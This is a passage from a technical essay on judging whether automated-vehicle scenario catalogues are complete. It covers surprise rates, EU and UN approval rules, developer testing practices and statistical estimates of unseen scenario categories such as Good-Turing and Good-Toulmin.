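The urn calculation would also fail if there were 100,000 very rare kinds of scenario. At the highD density of six scenarios per kilometre, each kind would make up about one scenario in a trillion, far below any rarity threshold a developer could test. A dataset could pass at p_new = 0.00001 even though the vehicle would still meet an unseen kind of scenario every million miles.

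These numbers are illustrative, and Koopman's slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Real traffic probably contains both sorts of surprise. Early fixes would then bring quick gains, and progress would slow once only the very rare kinds remained.

### How to count surprises

Koopman proposes tracking how often surprises occur. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), he takes the idea from software engineering, where people have spent more than 40 years estimating how many bugs remain in a program from the rate at which tests find new ones.

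A surprise, in this sense, is a gap in the requirements or something in the environment that the developer did not know about. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. This is a surprise if nobody had realised that yellow clothing needed attention, but an ordinary defect if the engineers had specified it and then made a programming mistake.

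To measure the rate, a developer collects every incident that might be a surprise. These include disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control, as well as near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm. Someone investigates each incident and separates the surprises from the defects. The developer then divides the number of surprises by the hours driven and tracks this rate over time. A rising rate can mean that the system has become worse or that the traffic has changed.

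The trend can also help distinguish Koopman's two cases. Suppose engineers fix each kind of surprise the first time it appears. With 100 kinds, they would expect about 63 surprises in the first 100 million miles and 23 in the next 100 million. With 100,000 kinds, they would expect about 100 in each period.

Koopman does not set an acceptable rate of surprises. If surprises occur every hour during testing, they will probably occur every hour after release. A developer who has seen none in thousands or hundreds of thousands of hours can reasonably assume that they will be much rarer.

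By the rule of three, if a developer has driven 300,000 hours without a surprise, the 95% upper limit on the rate of surprises is one per 100,000 hours. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would encounter one surprise every ten days on average.

The EU's approval rules give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet that met one surprise per 100,000 hours would exceed that limit if more than one surprise in 100 killed somebody, even with no deaths from other causes. So judging a surprise rate requires some idea of how dangerous the surprises are.

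Surprises may also come in clusters, which an average number per hour would not show. Koopman advises companies to plan for events such as a power outage, when many robotaxis could need help at once.

### Noticing that something is new

Koopman's metric depends on people looking for surprises. If a vehicle drives behind a loose ladder and by luck nothing happens, there is no disengagement or near miss, and the hour counts as free of surprises.

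Detecting unknown situations automatically is also difficult. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* argues that existing methods are poorly suited to this because they look for data with an unusual distribution. Some unknown situations change how the system behaves over time without changing the distribution of the data.

Regulators are working on measures of danger, which are easier to define than measures of novelty. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of such measures on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. People can use such a measure to find incidents to investigate, but it misses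 new situations that do not yet look dangerous.

Telling unforeseen situations from defects may also become harder. Some newer systems use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. At the same meeting, Japan raised the concern that the root cause of an accident is difficult to find in such a system. Without knowing the cause, an investigator cannot easily tell whether the developer overlooked a requirement.

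### What the approval rules require instead of completeness

Regulators cannot demand proof that a scenario catalogue is complete if nobody can provide that proof. ISO 21448 instead calls for evidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is low enough.

The mix of simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring in the UN rules comes from a multi-pillar assessment method that the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) developed. The method also includes an examination of the manufacturer's documents and processes. As de Gelder and colleagues explain, the test scenarios have to cover the ODD adequately. The method provides several kinds of evidence about the same system, but adequate coverage still has to be defined.

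In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains a minimum set of scenarios, including lane changes, turning, pedestrians crossing the road and motorway entries. It specifies precisely how difficult some of them are. For example, a car may cut in while an automated vehicle with belted passengers is closing on it at 60 km/h. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if more than 1.64 seconds remain before impact, provided the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. The provisions on traffic scenarios do not specify how many cut-ins a manufacturer must have recorded.

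Manufacturers must also generate scenarios that are not on the list, to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations". They can derive these from data or expert knowledge, and should not limit the scenarios' parameters to values already observed in databases. The approval authority checks whether the tests give "reasonable coverage" of the chosen scenarios. A manufacturer whose recordings passed the urn calculation would therefore still have to look for scenarios beyond those recordings.

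After release, manufacturers must immediately report collisions that cause serious damage or an injury needing medical help. Each year they report other events, including newly identified scenarios that matter for safety, as rates per hour or kilometre. If they modify the vehicle to remove a significant new danger, they must report it within a month and describe any "previously unanticipated scenarios". The annual figure for new scenarios could approximate Koopman's surprise rate, but the rules set no limit for it.

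The UN rules adopted in June 2026 are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, countries have to put the first into their own law, while the second lets them recognise each other's approvals. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

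Both texts follow the EU in avoiding a single threshold. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) that the texts rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the market.

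Coverage is part of that argument. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation 185. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in making the requirement sound demanding. Manufacturers must explain how they select scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and which methods, metrics and targets they use. Assessors then judge the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests. The quoted paragraphs don't give a number of scenarios or a percentage, and Foretellix expects targets to vary between programmes.

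This leaves the manufacturer to propose how its own coverage will be measured. Schallau and colleagues found in simulated drives that a coverage percentage depends heavily on which features are combined, so an assessor needs to see that choice as well. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the standards organisation SAE proposed in April 2026 that assessors could name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for tests of them. This would be a useful safeguard, similar to the counter-hypotheses of Glasmacher and colleagues, with the regulator looking for the gap.

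Officials are still working out the details. A guidance document for both texts appeared in November 2026, and in September a UN working party set up a task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information. In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to accept comments until July 2027. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the UN rules should not be taken as "the definitive validation of this technology".

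### What Kodiak and Nuro say they do

Kodiak, which develops automated trucks, describes two tools on its website. The first, Smith explains in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, estimates how often the trucks will collide. For each type of scenario, the tool combines how often a truck encounters it, how likely a collision is when that happens, and how severe the collision would be. Missing evidence raises the estimated risk, which gives engineers a reason to investigate situations they know little about.

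The second tool, BreakPoint, runs in simulation. It adds realistic errors to the signals inside the driving system and searches for those that lead to a crash. Smith reports that it found a case in which the system could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles. Kodiak estimates that this case would have taken tens of thousands of miles of real driving to occur once, but BreakPoint found it in minutes.

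This is an advantage over waiting, but a failure that occurs every few tens of thousands of miles is common compared with the kinds in Koopman's heavy tail, which each occur once every 100 billion miles. BreakPoint also varies errors inside the driving system. It can show that the truck reacts badly when a speed estimate is wrong, whatever the cause, and this could protect against some situations that nobody has imagined. Kodiak would not learn from it that a new kind of situation exists on the road. Smith gives no collision rates, so outsiders cannot check the result.

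Nuro also uses artificial scenes. The page *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows one that software generated from a written description to fill a gap in coverage. Engineers can use this method to test a cut-in in the rain without waiting for rain, but someone must first notice the gap and describe the missing scene. Nuro says elsewhere that it tests its vehicles in dozens of categories before approving them to drive without a human.

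In March 2026 Nuro began driving on public roads in Tokyo with safety operators on board. According to Claims Journal's *Nuro's Self-Driving Car Tech Hits Tokyo Streets in First International Deployment* (2026), the company had not trained its system on any Japanese driving data. Nuro presents this as a sign that its system can handle unfamiliar places. If it can, a developer may not need a complete set of local recordings for training, but it still needs evidence that the vehicle is safe in the new location. Driving with safety operators is one way to collect that evidence.

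### Waymo and the school buses

Koopman describes an ordinary situation that proved hard to fix. American drivers have to stop for a school bus when it extends its stop sign, and Waymo's robotaxis had trouble with this. A school district tried to help the company train them, but the effort failed, according to a March 2026 *Wired* article that Koopman cites.

School buses are a familiar category. A scenario catalogue for American cities would probably include them, and a few days of recording near a school would supply examples. The urn calculation and the coverage metrics could therefore both have given good results while the vehicles kept driving past school buses.

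Whether the failures count as surprises depends on the definition. Under Koopman's 2020 definition, they are defects if Waymo knew its vehicles had to stop, and they would not affect the surprise rate. In the later essay, he uses the broader term "edge case" for anything with too few examples in the training data, and argues that every mistake by a vehicle with working equipment is one. Under the 2020 definition, a company could report a very low surprise rate while its vehicles made the same known mistake every week, so a regulator would also need the number of known but unfixed failures.

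The case also weakens the assumption in Koopman's comparison that engineers can fix a surprise once they have seen it. He says it is still unclear why the training failed, but he suspects the cause is the use of systems that learn the whole driving task in one model. Such systems can learn sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but finding the training data that will remove an unwanted behaviour may be hard.

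### Does the public meet the unseen first?

If some situations appear only in operation, passengers, pedestrians and other drivers will be exposed to them, and few of these people agreed to take part in a test. Koopman expects surprises to continue but objects to learning from them only after harm has occurred. He points out that aviation would never have become as safe as it is if engineers had waited for planes to crash before fixing problems.

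Human drivers also meet unfamiliar situations on public roads, so the standard in the EU regulation is whether an automated vehicle increases the overall risk compared with a human driver in similar service. This standard is reasonable, but manufacturers cannot show that they meet it with test results that leave out the unknown situations.

Developers can also release vehicles in stages. Nuro's use of operators in Tokyo is an early stage. EU law also stages the release of driverless vehicles, which it has allowed since 2022 but only up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers for automated valet parking, where vehicles drive at no more than 30 km/h, but kept the limit for other uses.

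If 1,500 vehicles each drive 2,000 hours a year and encounter an unseen situation once every 100,000 hours, the fleet encounters 30 a year. A fleet of 150,000 would encounter 3,000. Limiting the fleet's size gives engineers time to respond to the first such situations before many more people are exposed.

How much they gain from that time depends on which of Koopman's cases is closer to the truth. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, a small fleet finds the more frequent ones early, which makes the larger fleet safer. If there are 100,000, the rate of surprises per hour barely changes even as the fleet grows a hundredfold.

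A vehicle can, however, respond safely to a situation it does not recognise. The EU regulation requires a minimal risk manoeuvre when the vehicle reaches the limits of its ODD or when a fault prevents it from driving. The vehicle slows down, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s², and stops in the safest place it can reach. The same manoeuvre could deal with thousands of rare situations, so it suits a heavy tail better than a separate fix for each one.

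Robotaxi companies also use remote assistants, people who help when the vehicle cannot determine what to do. Koopman considers them essential, but says the vehicle must detect when it needs help, and the assistant must understand the scene, have the time and controls to resolve the problem, and avoid mistakes that the vehicle cannot correct. Understanding the scene can take tens of seconds, which is too long to respond to something like a falling ladder.

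Both safeguards depend on the vehicle recognising that something is wrong. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it was not trained for, and calls the problem far from solved. Monitoring can reveal afterwards that a vehicle should have stopped or asked for help, and engineers can then try to correct the fault, but this comes too late to protect the people who were on the road at the time.

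## How much remains unseen: one missing category or thousands

How often a released vehicle meets something its developer never recorded depends on the combined probability of all the missing categories. The urn calculation by Hauer and colleagues considers only one hypothetical category, so it does not estimate this total. A developer who passes the test can reasonably say that no single missing category is common, but thousands could still be missing, each below the rarity threshold.

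The missing mass is the total probability of the categories that do not appear in the data. It is also the chance that the next scenario belongs to one of them.

Suppose a developer has 50,000 independent recordings from a motorway ODD. Besides the common categories, the ODD contains 1,000 rare ones that nobody had recorded before, each with an occurrence probability of 0.00001. In 50,000 draws, each rare category turns up 0.5 times on average and has a 61% chance ($e^{-0.5}$) of not turning up at all. The developer can expect roughly these results:

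| Number of recordings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare categories | 607 | 303 | 76 | 13 | 2 |

About 393 of the rare categories appear, and the developer adds them to the catalogue. The other 607 stay hidden. The dataset is large enough to exclude, at 99% confidence, a missing category with a probability of 0.0001. That conclusion is correct, because every hidden category is ten times rarer. Yet the missing mass is 607 × 0.00001 = 0.00607, so about one new scenario in 165 belongs to a category the developer has never seen. At the six scenarios per kilometre found in highD, that is about one every 27 km.

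One missing category could not have this effect. A category with probability p is absent from R recordings with probability $(1-p)^R$, so it adds $p(1-p)^R$ to the missing mass on average. This contribution is largest when p is about 1/R, because a more common category would probably have appeared already and a rarer one hardly ever occurs. Even then, it is only about 1/(eR), or one in 136,000 for 50,000 recordings. An average missing mass of one in 165 therefore requires more than 800 missing categories.

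The full urn calculation would require more recordings here because some categories were recorded exactly once. A developer can also use these categories, called singletons, to estimate the missing mass.

### Estimating the missing mass from singletons

The developer cannot count the hidden categories but can estimate their combined probability. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953 and which statisticians also attribute to Alan Turing. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains it as a form of leave-one-out testing:

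1. Set one recording aside and keep the other 49,999.
2. Check whether its category appears among the others. If it does not, this recording would have been new to a developer who had only the others.
3. Put it back and do the same with every other recording.
4. Calculate the share of recordings that would have been new.

A recording is new in step 2 only if no other recording belongs to its category, which makes it a singleton. If $\Phi_1$ is the number of singletons, the estimate is therefore

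$$\hat M=\frac{\Phi_1}{R}$$

In the example, this gives 303/50,000 = 0.00606, which differs from the true missing mass of 0.00607 only because of rounding. The developer doesn't need to know how many categories are hidden or how rare each one is.

The method works because the order of independent draws does not matter, so any recording can be treated as the next one. On average, the estimate equals the missing mass of a dataset with one fewer recording, so it overestimates the missing mass of the full dataset by at most 1/R.

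The number of singletons also distinguishes Koopman's two imagined worlds. A billion test miles produce almost no singletons if there are 100 kinds of surprise, but with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises met over that distance are singletons. The estimate in the second case is therefore one new kind every 1.01 million miles, which agrees with Koopman's figure.

### How accurate is the estimate?

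The example uses average counts, and a real dataset would depart from them by chance. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derived a formula for the typical error from the numbers of categories recorded once and twice. When the missing mass is small, it comes to about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\Phi_1+2\Phi_2}}{R}$$

where $\Phi_2$ is the number of categories recorded twice. With 303 singletons and 76 categories recorded twice, the typical error is about 0.0004. Allowing two typical errors in each direction, the developer could put the missing mass between one in 190 and one in 145.

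Guarantees that hold for every possible set of probabilities are much weaker. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the typical error of Good-Turing can reach about 0.0035 for 50,000 recordings, more than half of the estimate in the example. No other method could guarantee a typical error below about 0.0022. An older guarantee that they quote, from McAllester and Schapire, allows an error of 0.39 at 95% confidence, too large to help anyone decide whether to stop recording. But the worst cases are very unlike motorway traffic. Rajaraman and colleagues come close to the worst case with a population that has somewhat more kinds than there are recordings, all equally common, which leaves 43% of the probability unseen.

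The missing mass also varies between datasets of the same size. According to a bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the missing mass of a dataset of 50,000 independent recordings has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the average for that size by more than 0.0077. This bound also holds for any set of probabilities, so it is loose for most of them.

Very small missing masses are the hardest to estimate in relative terms. If the developer has only five categories recorded once and none recorded twice, the estimate is one in 10,000 and the typical error is almost half of that. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that no estimator becomes accurate in relative terms for every distribution, however large the sample. Guaranteeing relative accuracy therefore requires some assumption about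 the shape of the tail.

With no singletons, the estimate is zero, and the formula for the typical error can also give zero. Neither result should reassure a developer, because a very large number of very rare categories with a total probability of 1/R would go unrecorded, and therefore produce no singletons, 37% of the time.

Newer estimators improve modestly on Good-Turing. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, proved that the average missing mass depends almost entirely on how many categories one can expect to record once, twice, three times and so on. Good-Turing uses only the first of these numbers. An estimator that uses all of them has far less bias but varies too much between samples to be practical. Lee and Böhme therefore wrote a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate formulas and keeps the best, to search for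 an estimator with a small expected error on the given sample. The resulting estimator's mean squared error was about 80% of Good-Turing's, and it did better in over 96% of runs with at least as many samples as classes. That reduces the typical error by about 11%, roughly what a quarter more recordings would achieve.

In small samples, a few chance singletons can also change the estimate a lot. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, call such estimates fragile and propose a correction that moves them towards 50%. The correction is stronger when singletons make up a larger share of what has been observed. In their example, they asked a language model the same question 15 times and sorted the answers into six meanings, three of which occurred once. Good-Turing gives a missing mass of 0.200 and the corrected method gives 0.204, while the true value under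 the probabilities they assumed was 0.210.

Vipulanandan and colleagues ran 360 experiments on artificial data and collections of words. The artificial samples had 25 to 1,000 draws. On the artificial data overall, the correction estimated the missing mass about as well as Good-Turing. Good-Turing was sometimes slightly better for populations with a few dominant kinds and a spread-out tail, which are probably the closest match to traffic. A developer with 50,000 recordings has little reason to use the correction. In the motorway example, it would change the estimate from one in 165 to about one in 157, away from the true value.

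Classification errors are probably a greater concern for driving data. Suppose software misreads one recording in 1,000 and puts each misread recording in its own category. In 50,000 recordings, that adds 50 false singletons and raises the estimated missing mass by 0.001. The effect is moderate in the example, but even a dataset with no real gaps would appear to have a missing mass of 0.001, and adding recordings would not lower it. Someone should therefore check the singletons by hand. Software that puts new kinds of scenario into familiar categories removes real singletons, which makes the estimate too low.

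All these error figures assume independent draws. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) cites earlier work that gives conditions under which Good-Turing can still succeed when each observation depends on the one before.

### A stronger claim for a catalogue fixed in advance

A developer who fixes the catalogue before recording can put an upper limit on the missing mass without estimating anything from singletons. Let M be the total probability of everything outside the catalogue. The chance that R fresh, independent recordings all fall inside it is

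$$(1-M)^R\approx e^{-MR}$$

If the missing mass M is 3/R, the chance that all R recordings fit the catalogue is about 5%. So if they all fit, the 95% upper limit for M is about 3/R, or 0.00006 with 50,000 recordings.

The arithmetic is the same as for the rule that S must be about 3/p_new, but the claim is much stronger. The urn rule limits the probability of each missing category separately, so it would allow any number of missing categories just below the threshold. Here, every recording outside the catalogue counts as a miss, so the limit applies to the total probability of all missing categories, however many there are.

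In the motorway example, a developer who had listed only the common categories beforehand would expect 500 of the 50,000 recordings to fall outside the list. The test would fail almost immediately and reveal the tail, even though each category in the tail is too rare to affect the urn calculation at a threshold of 0.0001.

The test is still useful if a few recordings fall outside the catalogue. The 95% upper limit on the missing mass becomes 4.7/R with one such recording, 6.3/R with two and 10.5/R with five. Adding the new categories afterwards can only reduce the missing mass, so the limit still holds for the larger catalogue.

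The limit does not hold if the developer forms the categories from the same recordings. Every recording then has a category because the developer made one for it, so none falls outside the catalogue, whatever the traffic is like. After adding the 393 rare categories in the example, the developer could claim a missing mass of at most 0.00006 because all 50,000 recordings fit the catalogue, but the true value is about 100 times that. In the most extreme case, each recording has its own category, so all of them fit even though the next scenario will almost certainly be new.

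Splitting the data solves this. The developer can form categories from half of the recordings, freeze the catalogue, and count how many of the other half fall outside it. In the example, about 195 of the 25,000 recordings in the second half would fall outside, correctly giving a missing mass of 0.0078 for the catalogue formed from the first half. However, this catalogue contains fewer of the rare categories. Good-Turing avoids that loss by holding out one recording at a time, but it gives an estimate instead of a strict upper limit.

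Hauer and colleagues' workflow allows such a split. They suggest that software could form the categories from a subset of the recorded drives, and the remaining drives could then serve as fresh data. But they do not ask developers to keep the two apart, and their completeness check uses the recorded driving data without separating the part that formed the categories. If experts wrote the catalogue without looking at the recordings, all of the data are fresh.

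If a developer keeps updating the catalogue and stops at the first long run without anything new, an inadequate catalogue gets another chance to pass each time the developer adds a category and restarts the count. If its missing mass stays just above 3/R, it has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A developer who works this way should plan a final, separate set of recordings and accept its result.

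Applying the limit also requires a method that can recognise when a recording fits no category. The network of Roßberg and colleagues cannot do this, so its catalogue would always pass, even if categories were missing.

### Why a flat curve can mislead

Many developers would first look at a graph of the number of categories found against the amount of data recorded. This saturation curve rises steeply while almost everything is new and then levels off. Hartjen, Philipp and colleagues observed such saturation in 2020 in the driving manoeuvres detected in recordings, as Glasmacher and colleagues report. The manoeuvres counted were probably similar to those in a related paper by the same group, *Classification of Driving Maneuvers in Urban Traffic for Parametrization of Test Scenarios*, which describes what vehicles do in a city as manoeuvres and detects these in data from test drives.

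Glasmacher and colleagues drew two kinds of curve for inD, a dataset of drone recordings from four German intersections. One shows how many types of base scenario they had found as they went through the data, and the other tracks a parameter within the scenarios, the other road user's initial speed. Both clearly level off. The amount of data needed depends on the parameter and on how abstract the categories are, so a developer can't assume that two curves will flatten at the same point.

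The average slope of a saturation curve is the chance that the next recording adds a category, which is the missing mass. A flat curve is therefore evidence that the missing mass is small, but the number of missing categories can still be very large. Suppose an ODD contains 100,000 unrecorded categories, each with a probability of one in ten billion. Their total probability is 0.00001, so there is a 61% chance that 50,000 recordings contain none of them and the curve looks exactly as it would if no categories were missing. A fleet that encounters a million scenarios a day would meet about ten scenarios from the missing categories every day, and most would belong to categories that nobody had seen before.

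A stretch of R recordings without a new category can show only that the slope is probably below 3/R, and only if the developer chose the stretch in advance. A stretch chosen because it looks flat is weaker evidence, for the same reason that the first long run without a new category is.

A curve can also flatten because the software has run out of categories to find. Glasmacher and colleagues take their base scenarios from an ontology, which limits the number of types. The curve must flatten once the search has found them all, even if the recordings are full of events that the ontology omits. In a separate test, they found that every second of inD had at least one base scenario, which is some evidence against large gaps.

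Glasmacher and colleagues add that even a convincing argument for completeness can become outdated, because new types of road user or road layout may appear. They recommend regularly comparing the dataset with current traffic.

### Predicting how many new kinds will appear

Few published studies apply these methods to driving. One is *Fahrsequenz-Clustering zur datenbasierten Szenarienanalyse für die Validierung urbaner automatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (Ries, 2024), a German dissertation that groups recorded drives into scenarios and proposes two ways to estimate how many scenarios are still unknown. The aim is to decide whether to continue recording, for instance after a year at one place.

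Ries's software starts without any categories and goes through the recordings one by one. The first recording opens a group. Each later recording joins an existing group if it has the same number of road users of each type and if all of them, including the ego vehicle, move similarly to those in the group's first recording. Otherwise, it opens a new group, which gives the method a basic form of novelty detection. But a recording with three other cars can never join a group with two, so busy traffic may produce many rare groups that differ little in practice. Ries limits this by ignoring road users that never come near the ego vehicle.

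The real test data came from a T-junction in a residential area in southern Germany, where sensors on a mast recorded 105,704 driving sequences in a month.

Ries first proposes fitting two growth curves to the number of groups, one that grows with the logarithm of the number of recordings and one that grows with its square root. The developer then extrapolates the curve that fits better. Neither curve levels off, so both predict that new groups will keep appearing as long as recording continues, but at very different rates. The two curves can fit the existing data almost equally well and still give very different predictions. Suppose both pass through 400 groups at 10,000 recordings and 500 at 20,000. For a million recordings, the logarithmic curve predicts about 1,060 groups and the square-root curve about 2,570.

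The second proposal avoids choosing a curve. It uses a method that Good and Toulmin published in 1956 for a question about butterflies. According to *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016), the naturalist Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Alternately adding and subtracting the species counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on) gives an estimate of 75 new species.

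The general formula for the number of new kinds in additional data t times as large as the existing data is

$$U=t\,\Phi_1-t^2\,\Phi_2+t^3\,\Phi_3-\dots$$

where $\Phi_i$ is the number of kinds recorded exactly i times. To see why it works, take a category that occurs λ times on average in a dataset of the present size. The chance that it is absent now but appears in the additional data is

$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)=e^{-\lambda}\left(\lambda t-\frac{(\lambda t)^2}{2!}+\frac{(\lambda t)^3}{3!}-\dots\right)$$

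The chance of recording the category exactly $i$ times is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i/i!$. Each term in the series is therefore this chance multiplied by $t^i$, with alternating signs. Summing these chances over all categories gives the expected values of $\Phi_1$, $\Phi_2$ and so on, which the developer replaces with the actual counts.

For another 50,000 recordings in the motorway example, the formula gives 303 − 76 + 13 − 2, or about 240 new categories, with a typical error of about 25. The true average is 239. A developer could use this estimate to judge whether a second year of recording is worth the cost.

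The formula becomes unreliable when the data more than doubles. If there are ten times as many new recordings as existing ones, t is 10, and a single category recorded five times adds 100,000 to the estimate. A common category with 150 recordings subtracts 10^150. Ries therefore uses the method only for predictions up to twice the existing data.

Orlitsky and colleagues extended this range by cutting off the series at a random point and averaging over many cut-off points, which keeps the later terms from dominating. They proved that accurate predictions are possible for additional data up to some multiple of the existing data, and that this multiple grows with the logarithm of the existing dataset's size. Expanding a dataset from 50,000 recordings to 50 million would therefore increase the multiple by only about 64%. They also proved that no method can do fundamentally better for every distribution.

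Nobody can estimate the total number of missing categories from the recordings alone. Orlitsky and colleagues note that all methods for this problem assume a known minimum probability for any category that exists. If the motorway had a million further categories with a probability of $10^{-15}$ each, only about one in 20,000 sets of 50,000 recordings would contain any of them. The data would almost always look the same whether 607 or 1,000,607 categories were missing.

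This is a problem for Ries's definition of coverage, the share of all possible scenarios at a place that the developer has found. Ries accepts that the number of conceivable scenarios is infinite, citing giraffes on the road and aircraft making emergency landings, and wants to leave out scenarios below a chosen probability. Good-Toulmin predicts how many new kinds of scenario the next recordings will contain, without separating scenarios in this way. That number is more useful for deciding whether to continue recording than a percentage of an unknown total.

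### Finer categories raise the missing mass

The missing mass depends on how finely the developer divides the categories. Ries tested the grouping method on 149 simulated drives based on five standard European safety tests, and varied how far two paths could differ and still count as similar. The strictest setting put every drive in its own group, while generous settings produced only four groups. If the drives had been random draws from traffic, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next drive would belong to a new group would have been 100% in the first case and at most 2% in the second. The best setting put all but three drives in the expected group, but Ries could choose it only because the correct groups for simulated drives are known.

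The same dependence affects the main measure of this kind from outside driving. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures how often a machine-learning system will meet situations that have too few examples in its data. It defines blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. With a minimum of one example, this is the missing mass. A higher minimum is useful to a developer who wants several recordings of each category, as in de Gelder's coverage formula.

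Pal and colleagues measured blind-spot mass in motion data from wearable sensors and in 275 hospital admissions, which they sorted by the first four characters of the diagnosis code. With a minimum of five examples, it was about 95% in both. The match is probably a coincidence, although they take it as a sign that the problem is general. Any such figure depends on the size of the dataset and the number of states, and they had divided the wearable data very finely for this comparison. On another set of wearable data, they showed that blind-spot mass rises when adding posture and intensity turns 14 activities into 44 and then 78 states.

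The published figures are also not really Good-Turing estimates, despite the paper's subtitle. Pal and colleagues used each state's share of the sample as its probability, which gives a state that never occurred a probability of zero. With a minimum of one example per state, the result would always be zero, whatever was missing. The error is smaller with a minimum of five, because their method gives the share of the data in states with one to four examples, while Good-Turing would give the share in states with one to five. The true figure is therefore likely to be somewhat above 95%.

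Pal and colleagues did not study driving, but their measure can be applied to the motorway example. Almost all of the 1,000 rare categories have fewer than five recordings, so the blind-spot mass is about 1%, compared with a missing mass of 0.6%.

They also split a system's overall accuracy into its accuracy on well-supported states and on the rest, weighted by how often each occurs. The same split shows how much a small missing mass can matter. Suppose an ADS mishandles one in 10,000 scenarios of the kinds in its catalogue, but one in ten of the unseen kinds. In the motorway example, unseen kinds would make up 0.6% of the traffic and cause 86% of the failures. With the same missing mass, they would cause 0.6% of the failures if the ADS handled them as well as familiar kinds.

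## Whether recorded drives behave like independent draws

The urn calculation and the Good-Turing estimate both treat a dataset as a series of independent draws from the whole ODD, with fixed probabilities. In real recordings, however, scenarios from one drive resemble each other, developers record in only a few places, and traffic changes over the years. Hauer and colleagues state that they assume independence but do not examine how far real drives depart from it. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* makes the same assumption and leaves correlations between scenarios to future work.

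### A hundred scenarios from one drive

A car that spends an hour in a snowstorm may record a hundred scenarios in snow, but they provide little more evidence of how often it snows than one scenario would.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that consist of clusters, such as pupils from the same school or scenarios from the same drive. If each cluster has m members and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two members of the same cluster, the design effect is

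$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of recordings by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent recordings that would estimate a category's frequency equally well. The effective sample size equals the number of recordings if ρ is 0. If ρ is 1, all the scenarios in a drive are alike, so only the number of drives matters.

Suppose a developer has 50,000 scenarios from 500 drives of 100 each, and scenarios from the same drive have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the dataset is equivalent to about 8,400 independent scenarios. If all 50,000 were independent, the developer could be 95% confident that a category missing from the dataset makes up less than 1 in 16,700 scenarios. With 8,400, that limit rises to 1 in 2,800. With the same design effect, the 46,561 scenarios required in Hauer's example with 45 motorway categories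 would become about 277,000.

The table shows how the result depends on the way the developer divides up the driving, always with a correlation of 0.05.

| Drives | Scenarios per drive | Total | Effective sample size | Rarest missing category ruled out (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 8,400 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 500 | 200 | 100,000 | 9,100 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 16,800 | 1 in 5,600 |
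| 5,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 34,500 | 1 in 11,500 |

Doubling the length of each drive achieves almost nothing. However long the 500 drives are, the effective sample size stays below 500/0.05, or 10,000.

The design effect concerns the precision of an estimated frequency, while the urn calculation gives the chance of missing a category altogether. For a rare category, 8,400 independent recordings is the worst case. It applies if the category occurs about six times in every drive that contains it, as scenarios in roadworks might, because the developer then has only a sixth as many separate chances to record it. A category that nearly always occurs alone, but very occasionally fills an entire drive, can have the same correlation of 0.05. The 50,000 recordings are then equivalent to about 47,500 independent ones. A developer can check how known categories cluster, but not how an unrecorded one does,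 so the lower figure is safer.

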